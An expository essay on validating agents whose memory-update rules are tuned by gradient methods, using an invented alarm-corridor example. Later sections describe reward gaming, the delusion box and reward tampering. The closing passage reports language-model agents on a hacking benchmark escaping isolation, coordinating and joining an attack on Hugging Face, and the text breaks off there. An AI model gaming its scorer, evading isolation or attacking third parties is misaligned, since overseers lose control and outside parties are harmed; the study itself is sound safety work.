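# Validating the safety of agents whose internal dynamics are designed by gradients

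## What is an agent's internal transition rule, and what would it mean to validate it?

In control theory and machine learning, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in response. A single observation rarely contains everything relevant to that choice. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that receives the message "yes", which it can't interpret without the earlier conversation. Such an agent needs memory, but the full record of past observations and actions grows at every step, so in practice the agent keeps a summary and updates it as new observations arrive. The function that updates the summary is the agent's transition rule. An engineer can write this rule by hand, or leave some of its numbers open and have an optimisation procedure tune them to raise a score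 the user has specified. Kar and colleagues cite work of this kind on small memories from as early as 1999. A tuned rule may score well and still lose an important observation, so its safety needs separate study.

### The world and the agent's memory of it

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions, the probability of each next world state given the present one and the action, a reward for each step, and a rule that turns world states into observations. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next world state depend only on the present world state and action. The agent cannot use this property to ignore the past, because it sees only observations, and many world states may produce the same one.

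An agent's state is its internal memory, which it updates from its actions and observations. In *Adaptive Agent Design*, Velicheti, Bose and Başar (2026) write the transition rule as f_θ(s′ | s, a, o), the probability that the next agent state is s′ given the current agent state s, the action a and the new observation o. Here θ stands for the rule's adjustable parameters. Any information the agent has about its past must come through f. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each agent state.

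Many familiar designs fit this form. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, list a window of the most recent observations and actions, a finite automaton, and the belief state, which is the probability of each world state given the whole history. They also give two conditions under which the best policy that uses only the agent state performs as well as the best policy with perfect recall. The agent state, together with the action, must predict the expected reward as well as the full history does, and it must predict the next agent state equally well. A short window generally fails these conditions. The belief state meets both, but computing it requires exact knowledge of the world's probabilities.

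### The alarm example

An invented example illustrates these terms. A vehicle enters a corridor that ends in a junction. In 10% of runs, a hazard lies beyond the junction. A hazard always triggers an alarm at the entrance, but the alarm also sounds in 20% of the clear runs. The agent then observes nothing of interest for T steps ("blank" steps), and at the junction it either goes or stops. Going scores +1 if the way is clear and −c if there is a hazard, and stopping scores 0.

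The agent has two agent states, "calm", in which it starts, and "alarmed". Its transition rule has two parameters, so θ = (w, p):

| Agent state now | Observation | Probability that the next state is calm | Probability that the next state is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | alarm | 1 − w | w |
| calm | blank | 1 | 0 |
| alarmed | blank | p | 1 − p |

If the alarm sounds, the agent stores it with probability w, then forgets it with probability p at each blank step. The probability that the agent still remembers the alarm when it reaches the junction is therefore k = w(1 − p)^T.

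The policy that stops in the alarmed state and goes in the calm state sends the vehicle into a hazard when there is a hazard and the agent has lost the alarm. This happens in 0.1(1 − k) of all runs. The policy's expected reward is 0.72 + (1 − k)(0.18 − 0.1c), where the first term comes from clear runs without an alarm and the second from runs where the agent lost the alarm.

Suppose w = 0.99, p = 0.01 and c = 20. With a corridor of T = 10 blank steps, k is about 0.895, the agent drives into a hazard in 1.05% of runs, and its expected reward is 0.53. With the same agent and a longer corridor of T = 50, k falls to about 0.599, the agent drives into a hazard in 4.0% of runs, and its expected reward drops just below zero.

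### A table and a network as two forms of one thing

The alarm agent is a finite-state controller. It has finitely many agent states, and a designer can write its transition rule and policy as tables. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains the internal states of such a controller as a kind of memory whose capacity depends on the number of states. A recurrent network has the same two parts. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a policy based on such a network as an update function for a hidden state plus a mapping from hidden state to action probabilities. The hidden state is the agent state, and the update function is the transition rule. Unlike the controller's memory, the network's memory is a vector of real numbers, so it can take infinitely many values.

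The smallest possible network for the corridor stores a single number, h. At each step it multiplies h by 0.95 and adds 1 if the alarm sounds. At the junction it stops if h is at least 0.5. After an alarm and T blank steps, h equals 0.95^T, which is 0.513 at T = 13 and 0.488 at T = 14. Unlike the table, which forgets gradually and by chance, this agent stops for every alarm in a corridor of up to 13 blank steps and for none in a longer one, so its violation rate jumps from 0 to 10% between T = 13 and T = 14.

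The form of the transition rule also affects whether an agent's expected reward can be computed exactly. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes both finite-state controllers and recurrent networks as state machines. When a finite-state controller runs in a known POMDP with finitely many states, each pair of world state and agent state becomes one state of an ordinary Markov chain, and a solver can compute the controller's expected reward from that chain. Model checking, the exhaustive analysis of such chains, uses the same construction. For a recurrent network, the exact expected reward generally can't be computed, so researchers usually estimate it by simulation.

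### Climbing the objective

The objective is the number that the user sets the design procedure to maximise. Velicheti and colleagues use the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. In the alarm example, the objective is the expected reward at the junction.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient ascent changes every parameter in proportion to its slope, recomputes the slopes, and repeats. For the alarm agent at T = 10, with its policy held fixed, the slope is about +1.65 for w and −16.5 for p. Forgetting acts at ten steps and storing at only one, so gradient ascent lowers p ten times as much as it raises w. One step of size 0.0001 lowers p from 1% to 0.84% and the violation rate from 1.05% to 0.90%. Designers of larger agents seldom have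 a formula to differentiate and must estimate the slopes from runs.

The analysis so far held the policy fixed, but the best policy depends on the transition rule. With c = 20, going is better than stopping only while the chance of a hazard is below 1 in 21, or 4.76%. For the agent above with T = 10, a calm state at the junction means a 1.4% chance of a hazard, so going is right. With T = 50, so many lost alarms end up in the calm state that the chance is 4.8%, and the best policy is to stop at every junction, whatever the agent state.

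This gives the design problem two levels. On the inner level, the designer looks for the best policy for a given rule f_θ. On the outer level, the designer searches for the θ whose best policy earns the highest expected reward. Velicheti and colleagues pose the problem this way, with an algorithm that alternates between the levels. Sinha and Mahajan pose the two levels as separate questions and regard both as hard. In one of their examples, a world with three states and no informative observations, the best unchanging policy is to randomise, choosing one of the two actions with a probability of about 0.39. Always taking the same action does worse. If the agent could see the world state, randomising would never beat the best policy that doesn't randomise.

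Kar and colleagues drop the nesting and treat the transition rule and the policy as one parametrised object, improving both in the same gradient step. If a designer could solve everything exactly, the two formulations would reach the same best score, because the order of the search doesn't change which pair is best, but an imperfect search gets stuck in different places under each formulation.

### The objective and the safety requirement

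A safety requirement is a condition on the agent's behaviour over time, stated separately from the objective. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) formalises one kind as a safety envelope, a subset of the possible states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goals. The paper distinguishes this from regret bounds, which limit how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. The alarm example shows why safety and performance need separate treatment. An agent that always stops and one with perfect memory both meet the safety requirement because neither ever enters a hazard, but the first earns nothing and the second earns 0.72.

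Some requirements are absolute. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to accomplish the user's goal "but never delete files outside the working directory". Other requirements set a rate. For agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, the same paper suggests pass criteria such as success on at least 95% of runs. For the vehicle, an absolute requirement is "never go into a hazard", which an agent that goes whenever it is calm meets only if w = 1 and p = 0. A weaker requirement is "go into a hazard in at most 2% of runs", which the agent above meets at T = 10 but fails at T = 50.

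It also matters whether a requirement concerns one decision or a whole run. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) organises the field around this distinction. Its example of a single-decision requirement is that a robot must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. A whole-run requirement would be that no run ever reaches a collision. The alarm agent always satisfies the single-decision requirement "stop when alarmed", but at T = 50 it still enters a hazard in one run out of 25. The fault is in the transition rule, so checking the policy alone won't find it.

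*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for something close to writing the requirement into the objective. If a delivery agent must eventually hand over its package and never collide on the way, a designer can turn that property into a reward, so that optimising the reward also works towards meeting the specification. The paper concedes that learning from objectives in linear temporal logic, the standard formal language for such properties, is intractable in general, and that the learnable substitutes tend to produce very large structures. A simpler translation gives collisions a penalty of −c, but a procedure that maximises average reward will accept collisions when the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty. Under either translation, somebody has to keep the original requirement to check whether the reward produced the required behaviour.

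In practice, the requirements to validate an agent against are often missing. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents and found that most never state the requirements they test. An agent can pass such a benchmark, but no one can prove that it meets requirements that were never stated.

### Three kinds of evidence

Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking a system against a stated description, and "validation" to mean checking more broadly whether it serves its purpose. The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* explains that validation is needed because an optimal policy is optimal only for a given model and reward, so the designer should compare its behaviour with what is actually desired before deploying it. That comparison uses three kinds of result, each of which rules out different things.

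Passing a test shows only that the agent didn't fail on the runs tested. If the agent behaves randomly, it could still fail when the same test is repeated. The alarm agent at T = 10 violates the absolute requirement in 1.05% of runs, yet a batch of 100 test runs will show no violation about 35% of the time. The one-number network would pass any number of tests in corridors of 13 or fewer blank steps. Marzari and colleagues therefore hold that empirical validation alone cannot rule out rare failures. But as the Stanford AI Lab explains, black-box testing methods need no access to the system's internals, so they work on networks too large for formal analysis.

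Verification either establishes a property for every run that a stated model allows or gives the exact probability of a violation within that model. Relative to that model, a sound verifier never declares an unsafe system safe. When the requirement fails, many verifiers return a counterexample, a specific case that breaks it. The formula 0.1(1 − k) is a small example of an exact result, but it assumes that a hazard always triggers the alarm. If the real alarm missed one hazard in 20, the true rate at T = 10 would be 1.5% instead of 1.05%, and correct algebra on the original model would not reveal the difference.

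A convergence theorem about the design procedure does not show that the resulting agent is safe. Kar and colleagues prove that, over K training episodes, the average squared size of the gradient shrinks at a rate of 1/√K with high probability, which rules out a procedure that stays on steep slopes forever. But the slopes can also be zero for an unsafe agent. If p = 1, the alarm agent forgets at the first blank step. If its policy also stops only when alarmed, then for any T of 2 or more both slopes are zero, and gradient ascent leaves the agent unchanged even though the agent drives into every hazard. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work, writing that the convergence of their inner step "does not by itself certify" that the policy is close to optimal in the real environment.

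### Design, check, revise

The user writes an objective and a safety requirement, and a gradient procedure produces a transition rule and a policy. A verifier or a test campaign then checks whether the requirement is met. If it isn't, the designer uses the failure to decide whether to change the objective, the training conditions, or the set of transition rules the procedure may choose from, and then repeats the process.

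Suppose the requirement is the 2% limit and the corridor has 50 blank steps. The check finds a violation rate of 4.0%, so the agent fails. If the inner level chose the policy again at c = 20, it would pick the agent that always stops. That would remove the violations, but the vehicle would never pass another junction. A cap on forgetting is more useful. With w = 0.99, p must be no more than about 0.42% to meet the limit. At p = 0.4% the violation rate is 1.9%, and going in the calm state is again the best choice. The designer has to repeat the check after this change, because results for the old rule don't apply to the new one.

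Hudák and colleagues have built a working loop of this type. It trains a recurrent network, builds a finite-state controller that imitates the network, finds the world model in a given finite family on which the controller gets the least reward, adds that model to the training set, and trains again. The guarantee covers the controller's expected reward over the given family, but doesn't extend to the network. The corridor result is limited in a similar way. The revised rule passes at 50 blank steps, but at 200 it would send the vehicle into a hazard in 5.6% of runs, so any claim that the agent is safe has to state the length of the corridor.

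## How do gradients shape the transition rule, and what do the convergence theorems promise?

How a designer obtains the slopes for gradient ascent depends on whether they have a complete model of the world, a simulator that computes derivatives, or only the ability to run the agent and record its rewards.

### Differentiating a known model

If the designer knows the POMDP's probabilities, the Markov chain over pairs of world state and agent state gives the slopes exactly. Write P for the chain's matrix of transition probabilities, r for the vector of expected rewards, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards. The value V of a pair is the expected discounted reward from that pair onwards. It satisfies V = r + γPV, so V = (I − γP)^(-1) r, where I is the identity matrix. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

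∇V = (I − γP)^(-1) (∇r + γ(∇P)V).

The term (∇P)V measures what the agent gains or loses when a small change in θ shifts probability from one pair to another. The inverse matrix adds up these effects over the whole run. In the alarm example, raising p shifts probability from "alarmed" to "calm" at every blank step. With c = 20, a run in which the alarm sounded is worth −6.5 on average if the agent reaches the junction calm, and 0 if it is still alarmed. At T = 10, each blank step contributes about −1.65 to the slope for p, for a total of −16.5 over the ten steps.

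The computing time for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of pairs. *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2025), written in 2002, replaces the inverse with a sum of repeated multiplications by P. The method maximises the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, but the algebra is similar. Aberdeen and Baxter prove that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of terms, at a rate set by the chain's mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state stops affecting where the chain is likely to be. On a robot maze with 209 world states and 5 agent states, 500 terms gave a gradient within half a degree of the exact direction in 11% of the time the exact calculation took. The method also solved a two-robot factory task with 21,632 world states, although that task needs no memory. The gradients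 contain no sampling noise, but their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model.

### Estimating slopes from runs

Without a model, the designer can use the likelihood-ratio method, which statisticians developed in the 1960s. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*, a paper first published in 1999, apply it to agents with finite memory. The objective is a sum over all possible runs of each run's probability times its reward. The derivative of a run's probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm is a sum with one term for each random event in the run. The terms for the world's own transitions don't contain θ, so they vanish. For a parameter of the transition rule, what remains is

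slope = average over runs of [reward × Σ ∂/∂θ log f_θ(s′ | s, a, o)],

where the sum covers every update of the agent state in the run. A second sum, over the agent's choices of action, gives the slopes for the policy's parameters. The designer therefore needs to know the agent's probabilities but not the world's.

The estimate is correct on average but noisy. For the alarm agent with w = 0.99, p = 0.01 and T = 10, a blank step at which the agent forgets the alarm adds 1/p = 100 to the sum for p, while one at which it keeps the alarm adds about −1. Once the agent has stored an alarm, it earns a non-zero reward only if it later forgets. About 97% of runs therefore contribute exactly zero to the estimate, and just under 1% contribute about −1,900 each. The designer needs roughly 13,000 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true slope. Nearly all the information about forgetting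 comes from the rare runs in which the vehicle enters a hazard.

Meuleau and colleagues require every transition and action in the formula to have positive probability. At p = 0 the alarm agent never forgets, so every run contributes zero and the estimated slope is 0, although the true slope is about −18. To avoid this, they store an unrestricted number for each transition and convert the numbers to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results. The resulting probabilities are never exactly zero.

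Tasks that never end need a further change, because the sum of past terms would grow without limit. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011; originally 2001) introduces a parameter β below 1 that controls the estimate, and relates its correct value to the mixing time. In Aberdeen and Baxter's version for agents with memory, the designer multiplies the accumulated sum by β at every step. A companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, 2011), interprets β as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low β makes the estimate less noisy but gives early memory updates little credit for late rewards. If the alarm sounds 50 steps before the junction, the decision to store it gets 0.5% of its proper weight at β = 0.9 and about 60% at β = 0.99. *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Ghavamzadeh,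 Engel and Valko, 2026; first published in 2016) reviews another way to reduce noise, which is to subtract a baseline from the reward. This adds no bias.

Aberdeen and Baxter also reduce the noise by tracking the probability of each agent state instead of sampling one, which they can do because the algorithm has access to the agent's own transition probabilities. On the robot maze with 20 agent states, this raised the average score from 2.15 to 2.26 with half as many simulated steps per gradient, but computing took about 30 times as long. They also compared learning with and without a model on a maze called Heaven/Hell, where the agent must read a signpost and remember its direction until a later fork. All ten runs with a model passed a score of a little over half the optimum, in about 34 seconds on one processor, while eight of ten runs without one passed it, in about 11,400 seconds on 94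 processors.

### Backpropagation through time

When the agent state h is a vector of real numbers and its update function f is smooth, the designer can differentiate h directly with respect to the parameters θ. The sensitivity of h to θ at the next step is the direct effect of θ on f plus the current sensitivity multiplied by the derivative of f with respect to h. Backpropagation through time computes the same gradient from the last step to the first, which takes less computation when there are many parameters. If rewards also depend on the world's response, the simulator must be differentiable too.

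*Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (Anand, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this estimator is much less noisy than the likelihood-ratio one when the dynamics are smooth and don't amplify small differences. Over long runs, however, it multiplies many derivatives together, and the product tends to explode or vanish. For example, the one-number network multiplies h by a = 0.95 at each step, so an alarm leaves h = a^T after T blank steps, and the slope with respect to a is T·a^(T−1). The slope is 6.3 at T = 10 and 0.007 at T = 200. If a were 1.05, the slope at T = 200 would be about 3.3 million. To address this, Anand and colleagues differentiate only a short stretch of the run and use a learned estimate of the remaining reward, which introduces some bias.

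The network's junction rule, which makes the agent stop if h is at least 0.5, causes another difficulty. A small change in a usually doesn't change the action, and the slope of the reward is then zero. The designer can replace the threshold with a probability of stopping that rises smoothly with h. Gradient ascent then improves the smoothed agent, but results for that agent don't automatically hold for one with the hard threshold.

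Anand and colleagues study the joint design of a physical system and its policy, but their analysis of two-level gradients also applies to memory. Changing the design has a direct effect, with the policy held fixed, and an indirect effect, because the best policy changes with the design. If both levels maximise the same objective and the policy is at a stationary point, the indirect effect is zero to first order. For the alarm agent at T = 10, this means the slopes computed with a fixed policy remain correct when the designer also re-optimises the policy.

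### Comparing nearby designs

A designer who can't differentiate anything can still try two nearby settings and compare their scores. The designer draws a random direction u in the space of parameters, runs the agent at θ + δu and θ − δu for a small δ, and estimates the gradient as

g = (d/2δ) × (score at θ + δu − score at θ − δu) × u,

where d is the number of parameters. This works with any agent and any simulator, and it includes the indirect effect if the designer retrains the policy at both settings. It also uses the least information about the agent. For the alarm agent at T = 10, comparing p = 0.8% with p = 1.2% takes roughly 200,000 runs on each side to estimate the slope to within a tenth, compared with 13,000 for the likelihood-ratio method.

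### The algorithm in Adaptive Agent Design

Velicheti and colleagues build their two-level procedure around such comparisons. It has four steps, and the last three repeat for K rounds:

1. The designer runs a fixed "behaviour policy" in the environment and records its observations and actions.
2. For the current θ, the algorithm passes the recorded data through f_θ to generate a sequence of agent states, and learns a policy on those states by soft Q-learning.
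3. The designer runs the resulting agent in the real environment for M episodes and averages the rewards. This average estimates V_D(θ), the value of the design.
4. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next θ.

Soft Q-learning keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted future reward after action a in agent state s. Each observed step moves the entry towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next agent state. The learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). At a low temperature τ, the policy almost always picks the action with the highest estimate, and raising τ spreads its choices more evenly. The designer collects the data before choosing θ, so the same recording can be used for every candidate θ only if the behaviour policy does not depend on the agent state.

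The paper offers two optimisers for the last step. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) takes a gradient step using the two-point estimate. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all earlier scores, then tries the θ that maximises the predicted score plus a multiple of its uncertainty. It takes no gradient steps and can jump to a distant part of the parameter space.

### Does the learned policy converge?

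Standard convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Agent states usually break this assumption. A calm agent at the junction may have heard no alarm, or may have heard one and forgotten it, and these two histories carry different risks.

Velicheti and colleagues prove that soft Q-learning still converges with probability 1 if the process settles into a stable long-run pattern, the data include every action in every agent state, and the learning rates fall at a suitable speed. It converges to the solution for an averaged world, in which each agent state has one expected reward per action and one set of transition probabilities. In the alarm example with T = 50, "calm at the junction" would mean a 4.8% chance of a hazard.

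*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) is a close precedent that Velicheti and colleagues don't cite. It proves the same kind of convergence for a family of algorithms that includes soft Q-learning, with a fixed, deterministic transition rule in a POMDP. The newer theorem, by Velicheti and colleagues, allows environments with arbitrary memory and covers a family of random transition rules.

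In both papers the limit depends on the behaviour policy, because the averages come from the data that policy generates. The limit can also be far from optimal. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent with full memory earns 10. If the agent state is only the latest observation, the best unchanging deterministic policy earns 4.022, so ordinary Q-learning can't do better. Letting the policy repeat a cycle of three steps raises the best score to 7.479, and a cycle of nine raises it to 9.607.

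Velicheti and colleagues identify two gaps between their learned policy and an optimal one. The first comes from the temperature τ, which lowers value by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, this is about 1.1 units of reward. The designer can lower τ, but the theorems about θ require it to stay above zero. The second gap, which they call the essential one, comes from the memory. The policy can't use anything that f_θ has discarded, and the averages it learns from reflect the behaviour policy. Earlier results bound this gap in a POMDP if f_θ tracks the hidden state and its prediction errors die out over time, but the paper gives no bound for general environments.

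### What the theorems say about θ

The results for θ assume a POMDP with finitely many states and a closed, bounded and convex set of parameters. They also assume that f_θ varies smoothly with θ and gives every transition a positive probability. Under these conditions, Velicheti and colleagues show that the gradient of V_D can't change arbitrarily fast. Call the bound on its rate of change L. For ZOO they then prove that the average squared size of the gradient over K rounds is at most

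C₁/(ηK) + 2Ld²σ²/(Mδ²) + 2δ²d²L².

Here η is the step size, σ measures the noise in a single episode's reward, and C₁ depends on how far the starting design is from the best one. At the edge of the parameter set, the "gradient" is the movement that remains after projecting the step back into the set.

The paper sets η proportional to K^(-1/2) and δ proportional to K^(-1/4), and concludes that the bound shrinks as K^(-1/2). The terms C₁/(ηK) and 2δ²d²L² shrink at that rate, but the middle term has δ² in its denominator, so it appears to grow as √K/M unless M also grows. Increasing M in proportion to K restores the claimed rate, but halving the bound then takes about 16 times as many episodes. If M stays fixed, no choice of δ brings the bound below 4d²L^(3/2)σ/√M, however many rounds the designer runs. The theorem also applies to the average over all rounds, while the algorithm returns the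 last θ.

For Bayesian optimisation, the paper claims convergence to the best θ when f_θ is a weighted mixture of fixed transition rules, called base kernels. The paper adds up each round's shortfall from the best design and argues that the average shortfall goes to zero. This step also seems to need more episodes per evaluation. With three base kernels, combining the paper's inequalities gives a total shortfall of order K^1.05, which is too large for the average to go to zero. Increasing M with K would fix the argument, and a sharper estimate of how much information the evaluations give about V_D might also fix it.

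The paper makes no claim about safety, and its assumption of positive probabilities limits the safety claims a user could add. Every transition rule the theorems cover has some chance of losing a stored alarm at each step. Over the whole parameter set, that chance has a minimum above zero, so in a long enough corridor the memory of the alarm fades almost completely. The soft policy also has some chance of going when the agent is alarmed. So no agent covered by the theorems can satisfy "never go into a hazard", although some may satisfy a limit on how often they do.

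### The routing experiment

The paper's experiment resembles the alarm example. At the start of each cycle, the environment picks one of three targets at random and shows it once. The agent then sees only blank observations until it reaches a junction, where its action must match the target. The agent has two agent states, and θ sets the weights of three base kernels, each of which stores one target.

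| Method of choosing θ | Reward |
|---|---|
| Grid search | 0.474 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.474 |
| ZOO | 0.191 |

ZOO got stuck in a poor region, while Bayesian optimisation matched an exhaustive search. The problem had only two free parameters, which makes it easy for a global method. By contrast, Anand and colleagues found that their gradient method consistently beat Bayesian optimisation on problems with many design parameters. However, they had a differentiable simulator, so their gradients contained much more information than two-point estimates.

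Velicheti and colleagues also changed the base kernels. When all three were identical, so that θ had no effect, the reward was 0.462. When they were random noise, the best reward was −0.453. Choosing sensible kernels by hand therefore mattered far more than tuning their weights, which added only 0.012. ZOO started from good kernels but finished well below the 0.462 achieved with identical ones.

Biased data had a smaller effect. The reward was 0.489 when the behaviour policy chose its three actions equally often, and 0.448 when it chose one of them 90% of the time. The first score is 0.015 higher than the 0.474 that the paper labels the theoretical maximum. Either the set-ups differed or the scores contain sampling noise, which tends to inflate the best of many results. The paper gives one number per setting and no measure of spread, so a difference of 0.012 between base kernels could also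 be noise. The gap between 0.474 and 0.191 is much larger than the 0.015 discrepancy.

The theorems require every transition to have positive probability, but the experiment's base kernels are deterministic. On a blank observation, all three leave the agent state unchanged, and so does every mixture of them. The experiment therefore doesn't meet the theorems' conditions and can't confirm them. It also removes the main difficulty of the alarm example, because this agent can't forget while it waits.

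### What a stationary point can be

A stationary point is a θ at which the gradient is zero. Sinha and Mahajan call such points locally optimal, but a zero gradient can also occur on a plateau or at a minimum. Aberdeen and Baxter prove that the gradient for the transition rule is zero if the next agent state doesn't depend on the current one and the policy acts the same way in every agent state. A softmax table of all zeros, which is a common starting point, meets both conditions, so training that starts there can get stuck without learning to use memory.

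One step of gradient ascent on the policy may be enough to leave this exact point, but the gradient nearby is still very small. In the Heaven/Hell maze, agents that could move from any agent state to any other failed in all ten runs, both with and without a model. The model-based gradient was zero to within the computer's precision. Limiting each agent state to transitions to three randomly chosen others fixed the problem in this maze. Different histories then led to different agent states from the start, so the algorithm could attribute rewards to particular memory updates.

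In the alarm example, re-optimising the policy creates a plateau. With c = 20, going when calm earns 0.72 − 1.82(1 − k), which is negative for every k below about 0.60. For all those values the best policy is to stop at every junction, which is safe but useless. V_D is then 0, and small changes in θ don't affect it. Suppose the corridor has 50 blank steps, w = 0.99 and p = 2%, so that k is 0.36. A two-point test at p = 1.8% and p = 2.2% compares two agents that always stop, so the estimated slope is zero. An agent with p = 0.4% would earn 0.37, but the gradient at p = 2% is zero and doesn't indicate that lowering p would help.

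A soft policy removes the plateau, but the result can be worse. If the agent chooses at the junction with exact values and τ = 0.1, V_D is close to 0 when k is near 0, falls to about −0.024 at k = 0.545, and returns to 0 at k = 0.60. Between k = 0 and k = 0.545, better memory lowers the score because the agent becomes more willing to go while going still loses reward on average. Starting from k = 0.5, gradient ascent therefore makes the agent more forgetful and moves it towards stopping at almost every junction.

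## Does maximising the user's objective produce the behaviour the user wants?

A gradient procedure can climb its objective without error and still design an unsafe agent, because the objective may reward something the user doesn't want. The alarm agent shows how little it takes. For the policy that stops only when alarmed, rearranging the earlier formula for expected reward in terms of k, the chance that the agent still remembers an alarm at the junction, gives

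J(k) = 0.9 − 0.1c + k(0.1c − 0.18).

The coefficient of k combines two effects of memory. Perfect memory prevents a hazard entry in 10% of runs, avoiding a loss of c each time, and causes a needless stop in 18% of runs, losing 1 each time. With c = 20, as in the earlier examples, the prevented hazard entries far outweigh the needless stops. If the user sets c below 1.8, the needless stops outweigh the prevented hazard entries, and gradient ascent lowers k. At c = 1, an agent with k = 0.895 scores 0.728, while one that forgets every alarm scores 0.8, even though it drives into every hazard, which happens in 10% of runs.

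Re-optimising the policy doesn't help. After an alarm, the chance of a hazard is about 36%, so for any c below 1.8 the best policy is to go even when the agent remembers the alarm. The expected reward is then 0.9 − 0.1c for every k, so its slope with respect to k is zero and gradient ascent leaves the memory intact. But the policy doesn't use the memory, and the vehicle again enters a hazard in 10% of runs.

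The threshold of 1.8 depends on the alarm's false-positive rate, which the user may not know when choosing c. If the alarm sounded in 40% of clear runs instead of 20%, the threshold would be 3.6.

### Scoring the agent on its own memory

So far the score has depended on whether a hazard was really there. A user with no sensor beyond the junction can't compute that score, and might use the agent's own memory as a substitute. The agent then gets +1 for going when it is calm, −c for going when it is alarmed, and 0 for stopping. With the same policy as before, it never pays c, and it earns 1 whenever it reaches the junction calm. Its expected score is

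J = 0.72 + 0.28(1 − k) = 1 − 0.28k.

The slope for k is −0.28 for every c, so raising the penalty does not change it. Re-optimising the policy does not change it either, because going when calm and stopping when alarmed is already the best policy for this score. At w = 0.99, p = 0.01 and T = 10, the slope is about −0.25 for w and +2.5 for p. Gradient ascent therefore lowers w and raises p, making the agent forget until k reaches 0 and the score reaches a perfect 1. The same agent scores −1.1 on the original measure with c = 20.

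Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied an extreme version of this problem in which idealised agents with unlimited computing power have a "delusion box", a program the agent writes to alter its observations before they reach it. They argue that an agent maximising reward will use the box once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner, where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box and the maximum reward is 1. For r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that pursue a goal defined on their observations, or that try to predict their observations, also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge does not, because a box it programmed itself can teach it little about the rest of the world.

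The alarm agent has no such box and does not decide to deceive itself. Its sensor reports the alarm correctly, but its transition rule then discards the report. The optimiser found this solution by following a gradient, so the failure requires only a parameter that affects both the behaviour and its measurement, not an agent that can plan.

### Keeping the measurement out of reach

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways for an agent to corrupt its reward. The agent can change the program that computes the reward or change that program's input. In the paper's example of the second, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

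They analyse these cases with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from actions through the world to rewards. An agent can get more reward by influencing a quantity only if that quantity lies on a directed path from an action to a reward. The same test works for design parameters. Under the memory score, a path runs from θ through the agent state to the score, but no path passes through the hazard.

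The user could remedy this by computing the reward from the full history of actions and observations. In the corridor, a separate log could record the alarm, and the user could subtract c from the reward if the agent goes once an alarm has been logged. The expected score becomes 0.72 − 0.28c(1 − k), which rises with k for every positive c. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based reward exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, but they call the approach "perhaps impractical", because the reward function must distinguish success from failure using a record that the agent can influence.

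Their other remedy is a reward based on the agent's beliefs, which may be the internal state of a recurrent network. This resembles the memory score that failed, except that the agent evaluates future situations with its current predictive model and plans as if that model will stay in place. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent gains nothing by changing the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also be able to interpret the beliefs, and the beliefs must contain the relevant facts. Training a network to predict observations encourages it to remember the alarm only if some later observation depends on it. The network may therefore lose the warning if the agent sees only blanks and never finds out whether there was a hazard.

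Everitt and colleagues' idea of using the current model also applies to memory designed by gradients, which they don't discuss. The designer runs a frozen copy of the current transition rule beside the agent and scores the agent on the copy's memory. If the copy still has the alarm with probability 0.895 and c = 20, the slope for the agent's own k is about +5.0, compared with −0.28 under the original memory score. Changing θ now changes what the agent does but not how the user measures it. The method fails if the copy's memory is already very poor. At c = 20, the slope turns negative once the copy keeps fewer than about one alarm in 21.

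### The agents that studied their scorer

Everitt and colleagues judged, at the time of their analysis, that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. A case from July 2026 has made that judgement out of date. OpenAI was running language-model agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

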